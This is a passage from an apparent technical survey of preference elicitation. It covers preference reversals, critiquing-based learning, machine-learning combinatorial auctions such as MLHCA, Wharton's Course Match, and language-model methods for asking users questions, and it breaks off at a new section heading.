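Economists who tried to make preference reversals disappear mostly failed, but Slovic reports that two studies succeeded in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like dinners and cinema passes instead of money. So people can learn to be consistent, and some kinds of question distort their answers less than others. An elicitation program also repeats its questions, and it gives feedback if it shows how its recommendation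 changes. But it rarely penalises inconsistency, and a buyer who answers 20 questions has little time to learn.

A more ambitious reply is to let the program add features. Some apparent contradictions arise because the user has noticed something that the program doesn't measure. If she can name it, the program can add it as a feature, and a single utility may then fit all her answers. This works well when she discovers a preference she already had, such as a dislike of fan noise that she hadn't thought of until she saw a noisy laptop. It doesn't explain the Las Vegas bets, because the players already knew every relevant feature and the question changed how much weight they gave each one.

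The third option is to stop assuming a hidden true utility and aim for a choice that the user endorses after thinking it through. Slovic cites an argument he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein that people who design surveys about the value of nature should work like architects who build a defensible set of values, not like archaeologists who uncover one. They recommend breaking the decision into attributes and weighing each explicitly. A weighted sum is still useful here as a way for the user to organise her reasons.

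This fits the psychology best, but it makes success hard to measure. Simulated users can't endorse anything, and a person may endorse a choice the program led her to. Slovic describes a similar worry that the philosopher MacLean had about doctors. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create those preferences and has to avoid dominating the patient. A program that shows one proposal and asks for small changes has some of the same influence, since the first proposal may affect the user's final choice.

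### Asking why

*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) introduced a method that lets the set of features grow. It combines coactive learning with *critiques*, which are the user's reasons for preferring her version. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* calls this method the *Critiquing Preference Perceptron*.

To avoid tiring the user, the program asks "why is this better?" only when no set of weights on its current features can explain all the improvements so far. Suppose it shows the laptop user ML with a standard fan, and she changes only the fan, to a quiet one. None of the program's three features measures noise, so it asks why, and she answers, "It's quieter."

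The program adds a fourth feature, which is 1 for a quiet fan and 0 for a standard one, and gives it a weight of 0. The feature went from 0 to 1, so the usual update raises its weight to 1, and the next proposal will have a quiet fan if the constraints allow it. A reason can also combine several facts. For example, "I prefer indoor activities during winter" becomes a feature that is 1 for a winter trip with an indoor activity.

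A user's mistake can also trigger the question. If she contradicts herself by accident, there may be no weights that fit all her answers, whatever features she adds, and the program could then ask for a reason in every round. Teso and colleagues did not see this in their tests. They also tried a rule that estimated whether a contradiction came from a mistake or a missing feature, but it did no better.

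The regret limit gains one term:

average regret ≤ 2F‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + [(ξ₁ + η₁) + … + (ξ_T + η_T)] / (αT).

Here η is the part of the user's improvement that comes from features the program doesn't have yet. If α is 1/2 and missing features account for an average of 0.2 points of each improvement, the limit never falls below 0.4 points, however long she continues. A good critique removes the largest contribution to η. The limit falls to zero only if the mistakes and the missing features average out to zero, so *Constructive Preference Elicitation* goes too far when it states that the method is guaranteed to reach an optimal configuration eventually.

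### How well critiques worked

Teso and colleagues first tested the method on a map of 10,000 points covered by 50 random rectangles. Each of 20 simulated users liked being inside some rectangles and outside others. The critiquing method started with two of the 50 features, and the researchers compared it with ordinary coactive learning that had a fixed share of them:

| Method | Features | Rounds until median regret reached zero |
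|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning, all features | 50 | 11 |
| Critiquing | 2 at first, about 30 at the end | 41 |
| Coactive learning, 80% of the features | 40 | did not reach it |

With critiquing, the system started with almost no features and acquired the right ones by asking the user. It overtook the version that had 40 features but lacked ten others after 18 rounds, when it had acquired only 14. Using a rule to decide when to ask for a reason worked almost as well as asking in every round, with about a quarter fewer questions.

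The harder test was a trip-planning problem like the one in the Choice Perceptron experiments. The program began with 25 features, covering the time spent in each city and on each activity, and could acquire 92 others, such as total cost and travelling time. From about round 50, it did about as well as coactive learning with 60% of all the features (about 75), even though it had acquired only about 20. Versions with more features still learned faster.

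The simulated users made realistically modest improvements, since each made the smallest change that raised her utility. Their reasons were less realistic because, although they sometimes gave a minor reason instead of the main one, every reason was a real feature that the solver could already calculate. A person might say that a trip "feels rushed", and somebody would have to turn this into a formula. The simulated users' weights were also fixed from the start, so the results support the method for people who discover what they care about, but not for people whose priorities shift. Asking for reasons may cause such shifts, because people tend to choose what they can justify.

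Users can also add to a program's vocabulary before they judge its proposals. In *Co-DSL* (2026), a user and a language model together define spatial concepts for room layouts, such as a main sofa facing the television with a second sofa at a right angle. Once the user approves examples of a concept, the system can reuse it in other layouts.

### What people want from the interface

People seem to benefit from having a way to express preferences. Hong (2021) cites studies in which users without one often decided without understanding the consequences, explored fewer alternatives and felt less in control. *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface* tested a system that uses what it knows of the user's preferences to suggest critiques, such as a request for something cheaper. The system significantly reduced the effort of deciding in an evaluation with real users.

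In the holiday study by Pommeranz and colleagues, people did a task in which they changed one property at a time. This is the closest human test of improving a proposal. The task was harder than ordering properties, but people seemed to like it best of the four tasks that involved complete holidays. The researchers suspected that people will accept extra effort if it lets them express more.

A second experiment examined when people will give details about their opinions. Forty-one people gave a thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral rating to 30 songs and 30 pictures of celebrities. After each rating they could add stars, then an emotional expression, then a written comment, and they could stop at any point. They gave more detail when their opinion was positive or negative than when it was neutral, and more about things they owned, but few wrote comments. This suggests asking "why?" only about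 features or options that the user clearly cares about, although these participants had less reason to explain themselves than someone who would get a better recommendation by doing so.

In a third study, eight people tried four prototypes for stating job preferences and then designed their own. They wanted to see their broad interests, their specific preferences and the matching job offers on one screen, so that they could immediately see how changing one affected the others. They also preferred to start from a ready-made profile instead of a blank page, though most had trouble fitting themselves into one of the four provided. The participants were acting for an imaginary 35-year-old father, so the study can't show whether such an interface leads people to jobs they would like. If people form their preferences as they go, starting from a ready-made profile may also lead them to keep values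 they would not have chosen themselves.

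## Eliciting preferences over bundles from many people

The laptop buyer can have any machine the shop can build, because her choice takes nothing from anyone else. A government selling radio licences or a business school filling its courses has a harder task, because several people want the same scarce items and it has to decide who gets which *bundle*, or set of items.

With m items, each person has 2^m bundles to value, so 18 licences make 262,144 bundles. A bundle's value often differs from the sum of its items' values, since two neighbouring licences may be worth more together than separately, and two similar courses may be worth less.

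Nobody needs to know all these values. The aim is to find an *allocation*, a division of the items among the people, with a high total value to those who receive them. An allocation's *efficiency* is its total value divided by that of the best allocation. The *efficiency loss* is the shortfall from 100%, which is the relative regret for the whole group.

### Asking for values and asking at prices

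In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid for bundles instead of single items. Suppose firms A and B want two radio licences, North and South, and value them as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Firm | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The best allocation gives both licences to A, for a total of 12. Giving North to A and South to B is worth 11.

In a *value query*, the auctioneer asks a bidder what a bundle is worth. If the auctioneer asks A about North, A answers 6. This fills in one cell of the table exactly but gives little information about the others.

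A *demand query* gives a price for each item and asks which of all possible bundles the bidder would buy. At prices of 5 for North and 4 for South, A buys both and gains 12 − 9 = 3, compared with 1 from North alone and nothing from South alone. The answer shows that the pair is worth at least 9 to A, at least 4 more than North and at least 5 more than South, but it doesn't give any exact values.

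B buys South at these prices, so both firms want it. The auctioneer raises the prices to 6 and 5.5. A still buys both licences and B now buys nothing, so each licence has exactly one buyer and the market has *cleared*.

This also proves that the allocation is the best one. At these prices, A can gain at most 0.5 from any bundle, and B can gain nothing. The total value of an allocation equals the firms' gains plus the prices of what they receive, so no allocation is worth more than 0.5 + 0 + 11.5 = 12. Value queries rarely provide such a proof, because a bundle nobody has asked about might be worth more.

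Demand queries are the core of the *combinatorial clock auction*, which many governments use to sell radio spectrum. Each round, the auction raises the prices of items that too many bidders want. After the last round, bidders can submit values for further bundles. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that such auctions raised over 20 billion dollars between 2012 and 2014, and that large ones can take more than 100 rounds.

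### How many queries the worst case takes

Nisan and Segal proved in 2006 that if bidders' values can follow any pattern, guaranteeing full efficiency takes a number of bids that grows exponentially with the number of items, no matter how the questions are chosen. As with a single user, avoiding this growth requires assuming that the values have some structure.

One such assumption is that a bidder cares about a short list of bundles, and values any other bundle at the best listed one it contains. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes a classical method for learning the list. The program sets the price of each bundle to its current estimate of the bundle's value. If the bidder wants to buy a bundle at that price, the estimate is too low. The program then asks for the bundle's value and removes items one at a time, as long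 as the value stays the same. It adds the remaining bundle to the list.

Learning a list of k bundles drawn from n items takes at most k demand queries and k × n value queries. With five bundles and 20 items, that is 5 demand queries and 100 value queries. But if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, every bundle is worth more than any part of it, so the list must include all 1,048,575 possible bundles. An auctioneer who knew that the values were additive could learn them with 20 value queries. The number of queries therefore depends on choosing the right kind of structure as well as on how simple the bidder's preferences are.

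### One round of a machine-learning auction

Recent auctions let a program learn the structure from the answers. A typical round with value queries has four steps:

1. Fit a separate model of each bidder's values to her answers so far.
2. Have a solver find the allocation with the highest total value under the models.
3. Ask each bidder what her bundle in that allocation is worth. If she has already answered that question, solve the problem again without that bundle and ask about the one she gets instead.
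4. Add the answers to the data and start the next round.

Suppose the models currently contain these guesses for the two firms:

| Firm | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The best allocation under the models gives North to A and South to B, for a predicted total of 12. The auctioneer asks A about North and B about South, and the firms answer 6 and 5. In the next round, the auctioneer can't ask A about North again. If the other guesses haven't changed, the best remaining allocation gives A both licences, so the auctioneer asks A about the pair and learns that A values it at 12, not 10.

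When the questions end, the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total *reported* value, ignoring the models' predictions. A gets both licences, which is the best outcome, although the auctioneer never asked B what North or the pair is worth to it.

The models are usually small neural networks, designed so that an extra item never lowers a bundle's value and so that a solver can maximise their output. They can represent interactions among any number of items, unlike a weighted sum over small groups of items.

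### Combining the two kinds of query

Early in an auction the models are too inaccurate for choosing sensible bundles, so auctions that rely on value queries start with random ones. Few firms could say what a random bundle of licences is worth to them, and most such bundles don't interest them. Demand queries avoid this problem because the bidder picks the bundle herself.

But asking bidders what they would buy at given prices can't reveal every useful value. In an example from Soumalias and colleagues, ten identical licences are for sale. One bidder wants a single licence, worth 100. The other values x licences at 9x + x²/25, so each further licence is worth slightly more to her than the last. The best allocation gives her nine licences and the first bidder one, for a total value of 184.24. But she buys all ten at any price below 9.4 per licence and none at any higher price. The auctioneer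 therefore never learns what nine are worth to her, and the best allocation of the requested bundles is worth only 100. Efficiency stays at 54% however many prices the auctioneer tries, while a single value query about nine licences would raise it to 100%.

Extra demand queries can make the allocation worse. Suppose one firm values North at 400 and South at 2 but wants only one of them, while another values only North, at 1.1. Both ask for North at a price of 1, and only the first does at 1.2. The auctioneer now knows that North is worth at least 1.2 to the first firm and at least 1 to the second, and correctly gives it to the first. The auctioneer then tries a price of 401 for North and 1 for South. The first firm switches to South, which shows that South is worth at least 1 to it. Giving South to the first firm and North to the second now has a known value of 1 + 1 = 2, which is more than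 1.2, so the auctioneer switches to that allocation. The true total falls from 400 to 3.1.

MLHCA, the auction that Soumalias and colleagues introduced, therefore starts with demand queries and ends with value queries:

1. For 20 rounds, it raises prices much as a clock auction does.
2. For another 20, it uses the models to choose prices that are likely to clear the market. It looks for the prices that make the upper limit from the two-licence proof as low as possible, with the models' predictions in place of the true values.
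3. It asks each bidder for the value of the bundle she would receive if the auction ended now. This *bridge bid* would have revealed the 400 in the last example.
4. It spends the remaining 59 rounds on value queries chosen by the models.

The researchers tested MLHCA on four standard simulations of spectrum auctions. Two of them have 18 licences each and six or seven bidders. The third imitates a British auction, with three kinds of licence and seven bidders, and the fourth a Canadian one, with 42 kinds of licence and ten bidders. The table shows the average efficiency loss after 100 queries per bidder, over 50 auctions of each type:

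| Simulation | MLHCA | Best earlier method with value queries | Best earlier method with demand queries | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 licences, values depend on bundle size | 0.00% | not reported | 1.77% | 9.60% |
| 18 licences, neighbours worth more together | 0.04% | 0.39% | 8.36% | 17.44% |
| British | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.37% |
| Canadian | 4.81% | 7.77% | 6.94% | 7.53% |

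Soumalias and colleagues report that MLHCA cuts the efficiency loss by up to a factor of ten and the number of queries by up to 58%. The factor of ten comes from the second row. MLHCA found the best allocation in 49 of those 50 auctions, so its average loss comes from a single auction and the ratio is imprecise. The 58% comes from the British simulation, where MLHCA needed 42 queries to beat the earlier value-query method's result with 100.

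MLHCA reduced the loss by about a third in the Canadian simulation, which is the most realistic. The real auction raised 5.27 billion dollars, so two percentage points would be worth more than 100 million.

Asking value queries first and demand queries last lowered efficiency by up to five percentage points in the three simulations where the researchers tried it. In the Canadian simulation, leaving out the bridge bid lowered efficiency by 7.3 percentage points when the value queries began, and efficiency took about 20 more queries to recover.

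All the bidders were programs that answered honestly and exactly. Real firms would find the value queries demanding, since each answer may require a new business plan. Computing time is less of an obstacle. A simulated Canadian auction took a week on one computer, but real auctions rarely hold more than two rounds a day, which leaves time to compute between rounds.

Other researchers are also trying to shorten such auctions, both for bundles in general (*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) and for electricity traded among people who both produce and use it (*Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets*, 2025). The electricity method estimates each participant's values from the packages they chose at earlier prices, then uses those estimates to set the next prices.

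### Answers that serve the bidder

A laptop buyer has no reason to lie to a program that is trying to help her, but a bidder may lie to pay less. The standard protection is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payment rule, under which each bidder pays what her presence costs the others:

payment = (best total value for the others without her) − (value the others get with her).

If the auctioneer knows the whole table for the two firms, A receives both licences and pays 7 − 0 = 7, because B would have had both without A. A gains 12 − 7 = 5. In general, a bidder's gain is the total value of the allocation, counting her own true value and the others' reported values, minus the best total without her. She can't influence the best total without her, so she does best when the auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total, and honest answers lead the auctioneer to that allocation.

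With partial elicitation, this argument can fail in two ways. First, A may be able to lower its payment by influencing what B is asked, because the models choose B's questions partly based on A's answers. In the example with two rounds of value queries, nobody asked B about the pair. B reported only that South is worth 5, so the best known total without A is 5 instead of 7, and A pays 2 million less. Second, the auction may miss the best allocation even when everyone is honest, and a well-chosen lie could then lead to an allocation that is better for the liar.

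MLHCA counters the first problem with a technique from earlier work by Brero and colleagues. In three out of four value-query rounds after the bridge bid, it leaves one bidder out and asks the others about the best allocation among themselves. In such a round, it would ask B about both licences. Brero and colleagues proved that each bidder then does best by being honest if the others are honest, but only under two assumptions: that her answers don't affect the best known total without her, and that the auction finds the best allocation when everyone is honest. The second assumption is nearly true in the three simpler simulations but false in the Canadian one, where MLHCA loses almost 5%.

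Auctioneers can also restrict what bidders say. If A bought both licences when South cost 4, a common rule prevents A from later bidding more for North alone than its bid for the pair minus 4. Auctioneers can use the models to detect a set of answers that no possible values would explain. A firm whose lies are consistent with each other will pass both checks. None of the simulated bidders tried to manipulate MLHCA, so its efficiency results don't show how well these protections work.

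### Course schedules and reporting mistakes

Universities don't sell course seats to the highest bidder, and without payments it is harder to get students to report their preferences honestly. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models as stand-ins for students, cites proofs that only dictatorships always reward honesty and never miss a chance to make one student better off without hurting another. In a dictatorship, one student takes whatever she likes before the next one chooses.

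*Course Match*, which the Wharton business school adopted in 2013, relaxes these requirements slightly. It gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats. Each student then receives the best schedule she can afford, according to the preferences she reported. In a large school, one student hardly affects the prices, so she has little to gain from misreporting her preferences.

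A student can still make mistakes in reporting her preferences. Students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and may add a bonus or penalty for any pair. This is a generalised additive utility limited to pairs, and it has up to 325 numbers for 25 courses. In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) tested the system on 132 Wharton students before the school adopted it. On average, the students valued about half of the 25 courses and adjusted one pair, though most adjusted none.

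The students then compared schedules directly. Their reported values predicted 84% of these choices, and 92% of those where they strongly preferred one schedule. Three quarters of the students contradicted their own reports at least once. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when the prediction depended on the sizes of the values, not just their order.

These mistakes affected the schedules. Each student received one schedule from the new system and one from the auction with artificial money that Wharton was using at the time. The researchers compared the two in terms of the students' reported values and of their direct choices:

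| Measure | Better schedule: new system | Better schedule: old auction | Less envy: new system | Less envy: old auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported values | 79 students | 35 | 35 students | 4 |
| Direct choices | 56 students | 42 | 40 students | 23 |

A student envies another if she prefers the other's schedule to her own. The new system was better on every measure, but by much less when students judged the schedules themselves, because it had optimised for the preferences they reported, some of which were wrong.

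Direct choices are also an imperfect standard. Of the 115 students who received two different schedules, 17 reversed their answer when given the same comparison again, so some apparent reporting mistakes may have been slips in the comparisons or cases where the student had almost no preference. The students also knew they would not have to attend the schedules they chose. After Wharton introduced the system, the share of students who called course assignment effective rose from 24% to 53%.

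Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, try to correct the mistakes by asking students to compare schedules. Their program trains a model on a student's reported values, finds the affordable schedule with the highest predicted utility, and inserts it into a ranked list of schedules she has already judged. To place it, she compares the new schedule with one near the middle of the list, then with one in the half where it belongs, and so on. With 25 answers, the program can rank at least ten schedules, which gives her preference between the two schedules in each of at least 45 pairs.

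They simulated 100 students who made mistakes about as often as Budish and Kessler's. The figures are percentages of the average utility that Course Match would achieve with complete and correct preferences:

| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match, no mistakes | 98.8% | 72.7% |
| Students choose in random order | 76.5% | 30.3% |
| Course Match, with mistakes | 79.3% | 41.5% |
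| With 10 comparisons per student | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| With 20 comparisons per student | 90.2% | 55.1% |

The average student lost only 1.2 points because reports were limited to pairs of courses, and almost 20 more because of mistakes. Ten comparisons recovered about two fifths of that loss, but ten chosen at random raised the average by just 0.6 points.

The simulation may exaggerate the damage. It treats every blank as a value the student forgot to enter, but a real student may leave a course blank because she doesn't want it. The simulated students also answered every comparison correctly in the main test, although the researchers report that the gains remained high when many answers were wrong.

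## Asking in ordinary language

Wharton's form accepts only points for courses and pairs of courses. If the questions came from a language model, a student could write that she wants her courses close together so that she has an extra day off, even if nobody had listed "a free day" as a feature beforehand.

A sentence is harder to interpret than a choice between two laptops, because the program has to estimate what the sentence implies, whereas the choice gives it an inequality between weights. *ASTOR* (2026) describes fixed rules for interpreting travel requests. They treat words like "must" and "cannot" as signs of hard constraints, "should" and "important" as signs of strong preferences, and "prefer" and "ideally" as signs of weak ones. "Prefer not" always counts as weak, although a polite traveller who would "prefer not to fly" may mean that she won't.

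Translating the user's words can matter more than choosing the next question. *SAILOR* (2026) describes an assistant that asks for numbers missing from a user's description of an optimisation problem and then solves the problem again. Switching the language model that did the translating changed the results by tens of percentage points. Using the solver to decide which question to ask first made no detectable difference, at least with an idealised simulated user. A solver should still do the optimisation. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) reports that language models are unreliable at optimising by themselves but can translate constraints and preferences into code for a solver.

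### Simply asking, or keeping track of the odds

Suppose the laptop shop asks a customer what she needs, and she replies, "Something for reading on the train." The shop can continue in two main ways.

One approach is to let the language model carry on the conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a prompted model asks free-form questions and then predicts the user's decisions from the transcript. It might ask a shopper about her commute and find that the seats have no sockets, so battery life matters to her even though it isn't one of the shop's three features. This method doesn't measure the model's remaining uncertainty about the user's preferences, so the model may ask questions whose answers it could have predicted.

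The second way is to keep an explicit probability distribution over her preferences. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, in which the language model extracts the features and puts the questions into words, while a Bayesian program selects the question that would be most informative.

In the shop example, types A and B together make up 70% of customers and care most about memory, while type C cares most about the screen. Suppose the program estimates that 10% of types A and B would mention reading on the train, compared with 40% of type C. If a customer mentions it, the probability that the customer is type C rises from 0.3 to 0.63 by Bayes' rule, and the best recommendation changes from MS to SL. MS would have remained the best if the program had estimated 15% for type C instead of 40%, so the recommendation depends on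 a number that the customer did not provide.

The distribution also helps to compare follow-up questions. "Do you carry your laptop around a lot?" sounds natural, but all three types want a light body, so the answer would probably be yes for any of them. "Do you keep many programs open at once?" separates types A and B from type C. If the types answered it reliably, it would provide 0.95 bits of information, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question. The weakness of this design is that the distribution covers only features already in the program, so it leaves out battery life until somebody adds it.

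Researchers have tested both designs with real people. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* compared the model's predictions with users' own decisions. In Handa and colleagues' user studies, OPEN did better than existing methods based on language models or on Bayesian design.

### Answering an auction's questions for a bidder

A bidder in a combinatorial auction may face dozens of questions about bundles. Huang and colleagues tested *proxies*, programs that talk to the bidder in ordinary language and deal with the auctioneer on her behalf. When the auctioneer offers a bundle at certain prices, the proxy's language model can accept it or ask the bidder a value query or a demand query.

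They compared versions of the proxy with the classical method that learns a list of bundles. Each auction had three bidders and six items, such as headphones and tablets or jars of jam.

| Proxy | Interactions per bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Classical method | about 10 |
| Language model chooses the queries | about 10 |
| It also estimates the values of bundles it hasn't asked about | 4 |
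| It also begins with one open question | 2 |

Letting a language model choose the queries made little difference. Most of the improvement came from using the conversation to guess the values of other bundles. Since guesses that are too high could make a bidder overpay, the proxy reports only 75% of each guessed value. If it estimates that a pair of licences is worth 12 million dollars to the bidder, it reports 9 million.

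Guesses alone may never lead to the best allocation, so a hybrid version switches to the classical method after ten rounds and shrinks the remaining guesses by 5% per round. The hybrid improved as quickly as the best version at first and eventually found the best allocation. It needed about ten more interactions than the classical method to learn a bidder's exact values.

All 27 bidders were simulations run by GPT-4o-mini, the same model that powered the proxies. This may have made their values easier to estimate than those of a real firm. Huang and colleagues checked that a model from another company assigned similar values when given the same descriptions of bidders, but they didn't test proxies run by one company's model with bidders run by another's. The method also needs an estimate for every bundle, which is easy with the 64 bundles here but not in an auction of 18 licences.

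### One paragraph instead of twenty comparisons

In their study of course allocation, Soumalias and colleagues replace the conversation with a single written description. A student fills in the usual Course Match form and describes the schedule she wants. A language model reads her description and answers about 300 comparisons between schedules for her. The allocation mechanism trains its model of her preferences on these answers instead of her own.

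In simulations, this method raised the value of a student's schedule by 19.3% compared with using the form alone, and 74% of students got a better schedule. The earlier method, in which each student answers 20 comparisons herself, raised it by 14.2%.

The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered only 72% of the comparisons correctly. That was enough partly because there were so many comparisons and partly because the training method works despite some wrong answers. With a standard training method, the gain fell to 8.3%. Before choosing, the model also had to work through a template, listing how each schedule matched the student's wishes and which courses complemented or duplicated each other. Without the template, its accuracy dropped to about 60% and the gain was no longer statistically significant.

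Soumalias and colleagues also replaced the language model with a program that made mistakes at random, to see how accurate the answers have to be:

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

They proved that a student's true values still fit the answers best as long as more than half the answers are correct. In practice this isn't enough, since in the last row 300 answers that were barely better than guesses made the schedule worse. In the first row, random mistakes at 70% accuracy did less harm than the language model's own mistakes at 72%, probably because the language model repeats its mistakes, for instance whenever a comparison depends on how much one course is worth relative to another. Soumalias and colleagues noticed that it was weak at such numerical trade-offs.

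The simulation probably overstates the method's benefit. Another language model wrote each description from the student's complete and correct preferences, and was told to leave out the numbers. A real student who forgets a course on the form may well forget it in her paragraph too. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes on the form, the method gained only 3.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. Every course also had unlimited seats, so the students never competed for places. On the other hand, the models in this study and the auction study are old and small by current standards. In a short trial, a stronger model answered over 80% of the comparisons correctly, but Soumalias and colleagues stopped the trial because of its cost.

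### Better questions for strangers

Work from 2026 concentrates on making language models ask better questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn what a user wanted led to answers worse than a generic one.

A method called CAPE learns from other people's complete preferences which ones tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions about how she wants an assistant to answer, and infers the rest. For example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving, and CAPE asks both whether they like a conversational tone. It next asks the user who says yes about humour, and the one who says no about formal definitions. Each user had three preferences, and CAPE identified them all.

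Bose and colleagues scored the assistant's final answers on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the results were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompted language model asks | 25% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning asks | 68.5% |
| No questions, assume average preferences | 75.5% |
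| CAPE | 80.8% |

CAPE has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models have 8 billion. But most of its score comes from information about the population, since assuming average preferences without asking anything already beat both language models. Choosing the questions well added little. Six random questions did as well as five chosen by CAPE.

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) plans further ahead. A language model proposes three questions, estimates how likely each answer would be under every hypothesis, and looks two questions ahead to find which question should yield the most information. This raised the success rate from 58% to 83% in Twenty Questions, where a player has to identify a hidden thing, and from 28% to 46% in murder mysteries with five suspects.

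A rival method that eliminated every hypothesis contradicted by an answer scored only 60% in Twenty Questions and 29% in the mysteries. When Arnould and colleagues changed it to treat answers as uncertain evidence, it scored 90% in Twenty Questions but only 33% in the mysteries. So treating answers as uncertain explains the whole improvement in Twenty Questions, the simpler game.

Estimating all these probabilities during a conversation is slow, so several groups train the model to ask informative questions without doing the calculation each time. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, rewarded a model for informative questions and correct guesses in Twenty Questions. The training more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, which then played at least 25 times faster than a method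 that does the calculation during the game. But on simulated medical interviews, its accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points, and a larger model's by 0.1.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained the reasoning that precedes each question as well. After their model had practised on guessing games about diseases, its interviews led to the right diagnosis in 90% of cases outside the specialty it had practised on, compared with 85% before training. With 92 cases, that difference could be due to chance. They also showed that an incomplete training distribution can mislead a model. One that had practised only on mammals did worse on other animals than an untrained model, because the answer to "Is it a mammal?" had always been yes during practice.

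Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, come closest to the problem of learning weights. A simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes of films and answers ten comparisons, and the program then recommends one of 40 films she hasn't seen. They trained a language model to imitate a Bayesian program on this task. When the model learned to imitate only the program's questions and recommendations, it recommended the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time. When it also learned to write down the program's estimates of the weights and of each film's utility, this rose to 34.5%, compared with 41% for the Bayesian program. The first version asked reasonably informative questions but couldn't use the answers to make a good recommendation. Training on two kinds of task didn't improve the model's performance on a third.

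A hidden animal stays the same however the player asks about it, which may not be true of a preference. It therefore matters what each test measured and who answered the questions:

| Study | What it measured | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* | preferences | people |
| Handa and colleagues | preferences | people |
| Huang and colleagues | preferences over bundles | language model |
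| Soumalias and colleagues | preferences over schedules | language model, from simulated students' descriptions |
| Bose and colleagues | preferences about answers | simulated users |
| Arnould and colleagues | guessing games | language model |
| Hartmann and colleagues | guessing game, medical interviews | language model |
| Kriz and colleagues | guessing games, medical interviews | language model |
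| Li and colleagues | film preferences, two puzzles | simulated users |

### Ask or guess?

A language model can also fill in whatever the user left out. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the choice between asking and guessing. A user's preferences are a string of n yes-or-no features. She belongs to one of two groups, whose members start with all zeros or all ones, and each feature then flips with probability p. The system knows p and the sizes of the groups. It asks about k features and guesses the others, and if it gets B of them wrong, her utility is

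U = n − k − B.

The user gains a point for each feature the system guesses correctly and none for each feature she has to state herself. A question is therefore worth asking only if its expected value of information, the points it should add by improving the remaining guesses, exceeds the points given up by asking it.

Suppose a trip has ten features and travellers fall into two equally large groups, one that likes museums and one that likes cafés. Without asking anything, the system gets half the features right on average, for an expected utility of 5. After one question, it guesses that the other nine features match the answer. If a traveller's preference on each feature independently differs from their group's with probability p, a guess is correct when both preferences differ or neither does, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². For p = 0.1 this is 0.82, so the nine guesses have an expected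 utility of 9 × 0.82 = 7.38.

| Questions | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 5.22 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 4.64 | 4.16 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 4.30 | 3.71 |

The second question is never worth asking here. If its answer agrees with the first, the system makes the same guesses as before, with more confidence. If the answers disagree, the system is back to even odds. On average, the second question doesn't make the guesses more accurate, and it uses up one of them. Even the first question is worth asking only if p is below one third, because otherwise travellers in the same group have too little in common.

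Suppose 90% of travellers belong to the museum group and p is 0.1. A system that guesses "museum" every time gets 82% of features right, for a utility of 8.2. Even if one question revealed the traveller's group with certainty, the other nine guesses would be right only 90% of the time, for a utility of 8.1. The best policy is therefore to ask nothing. Museum lovers then get nine of their ten wishes on average, and café lovers get one.

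A designer who gives more weight to the worst-off users may want to ask more questions. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as the ones she likes and subtracting 0.3 points per question. Four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and to all ten with a stronger aversion. In the theoretical model, where the user loses a full point per question, the best number eventually falls again, because a user who has to state every feature gains nothing.

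The model doesn't allow the system to ask which group a user belongs to, since the groups may have no obvious names and some users may not want to say. But an open question can sometimes reveal the group. If a traveller from one of two equally large groups could say, "I'm more of a café person," and answering lowered her utility by one point, the system would guess nine of the ten features correctly when p is 0.1. Her utility would be 8, compared with 7.38 for the best question about a single feature.

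## How elicitation errors affect the recommendation

A program's estimate of what a user wants is never exactly right, whether the program asks or guesses. The user may have given a mistaken answer, or too few answers to determine the weights. The program may lack a feature that matters to her, or an interaction between features. The recommendation may also be wrong because the solver stopped before it found the best configuration. Asking more questions reliably helps only when there were too few. More answers can also outweigh mistaken ones if the program allows for mistakes, but they can't reveal a feature that no question involves.

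### From wrong weights to a wrong choice

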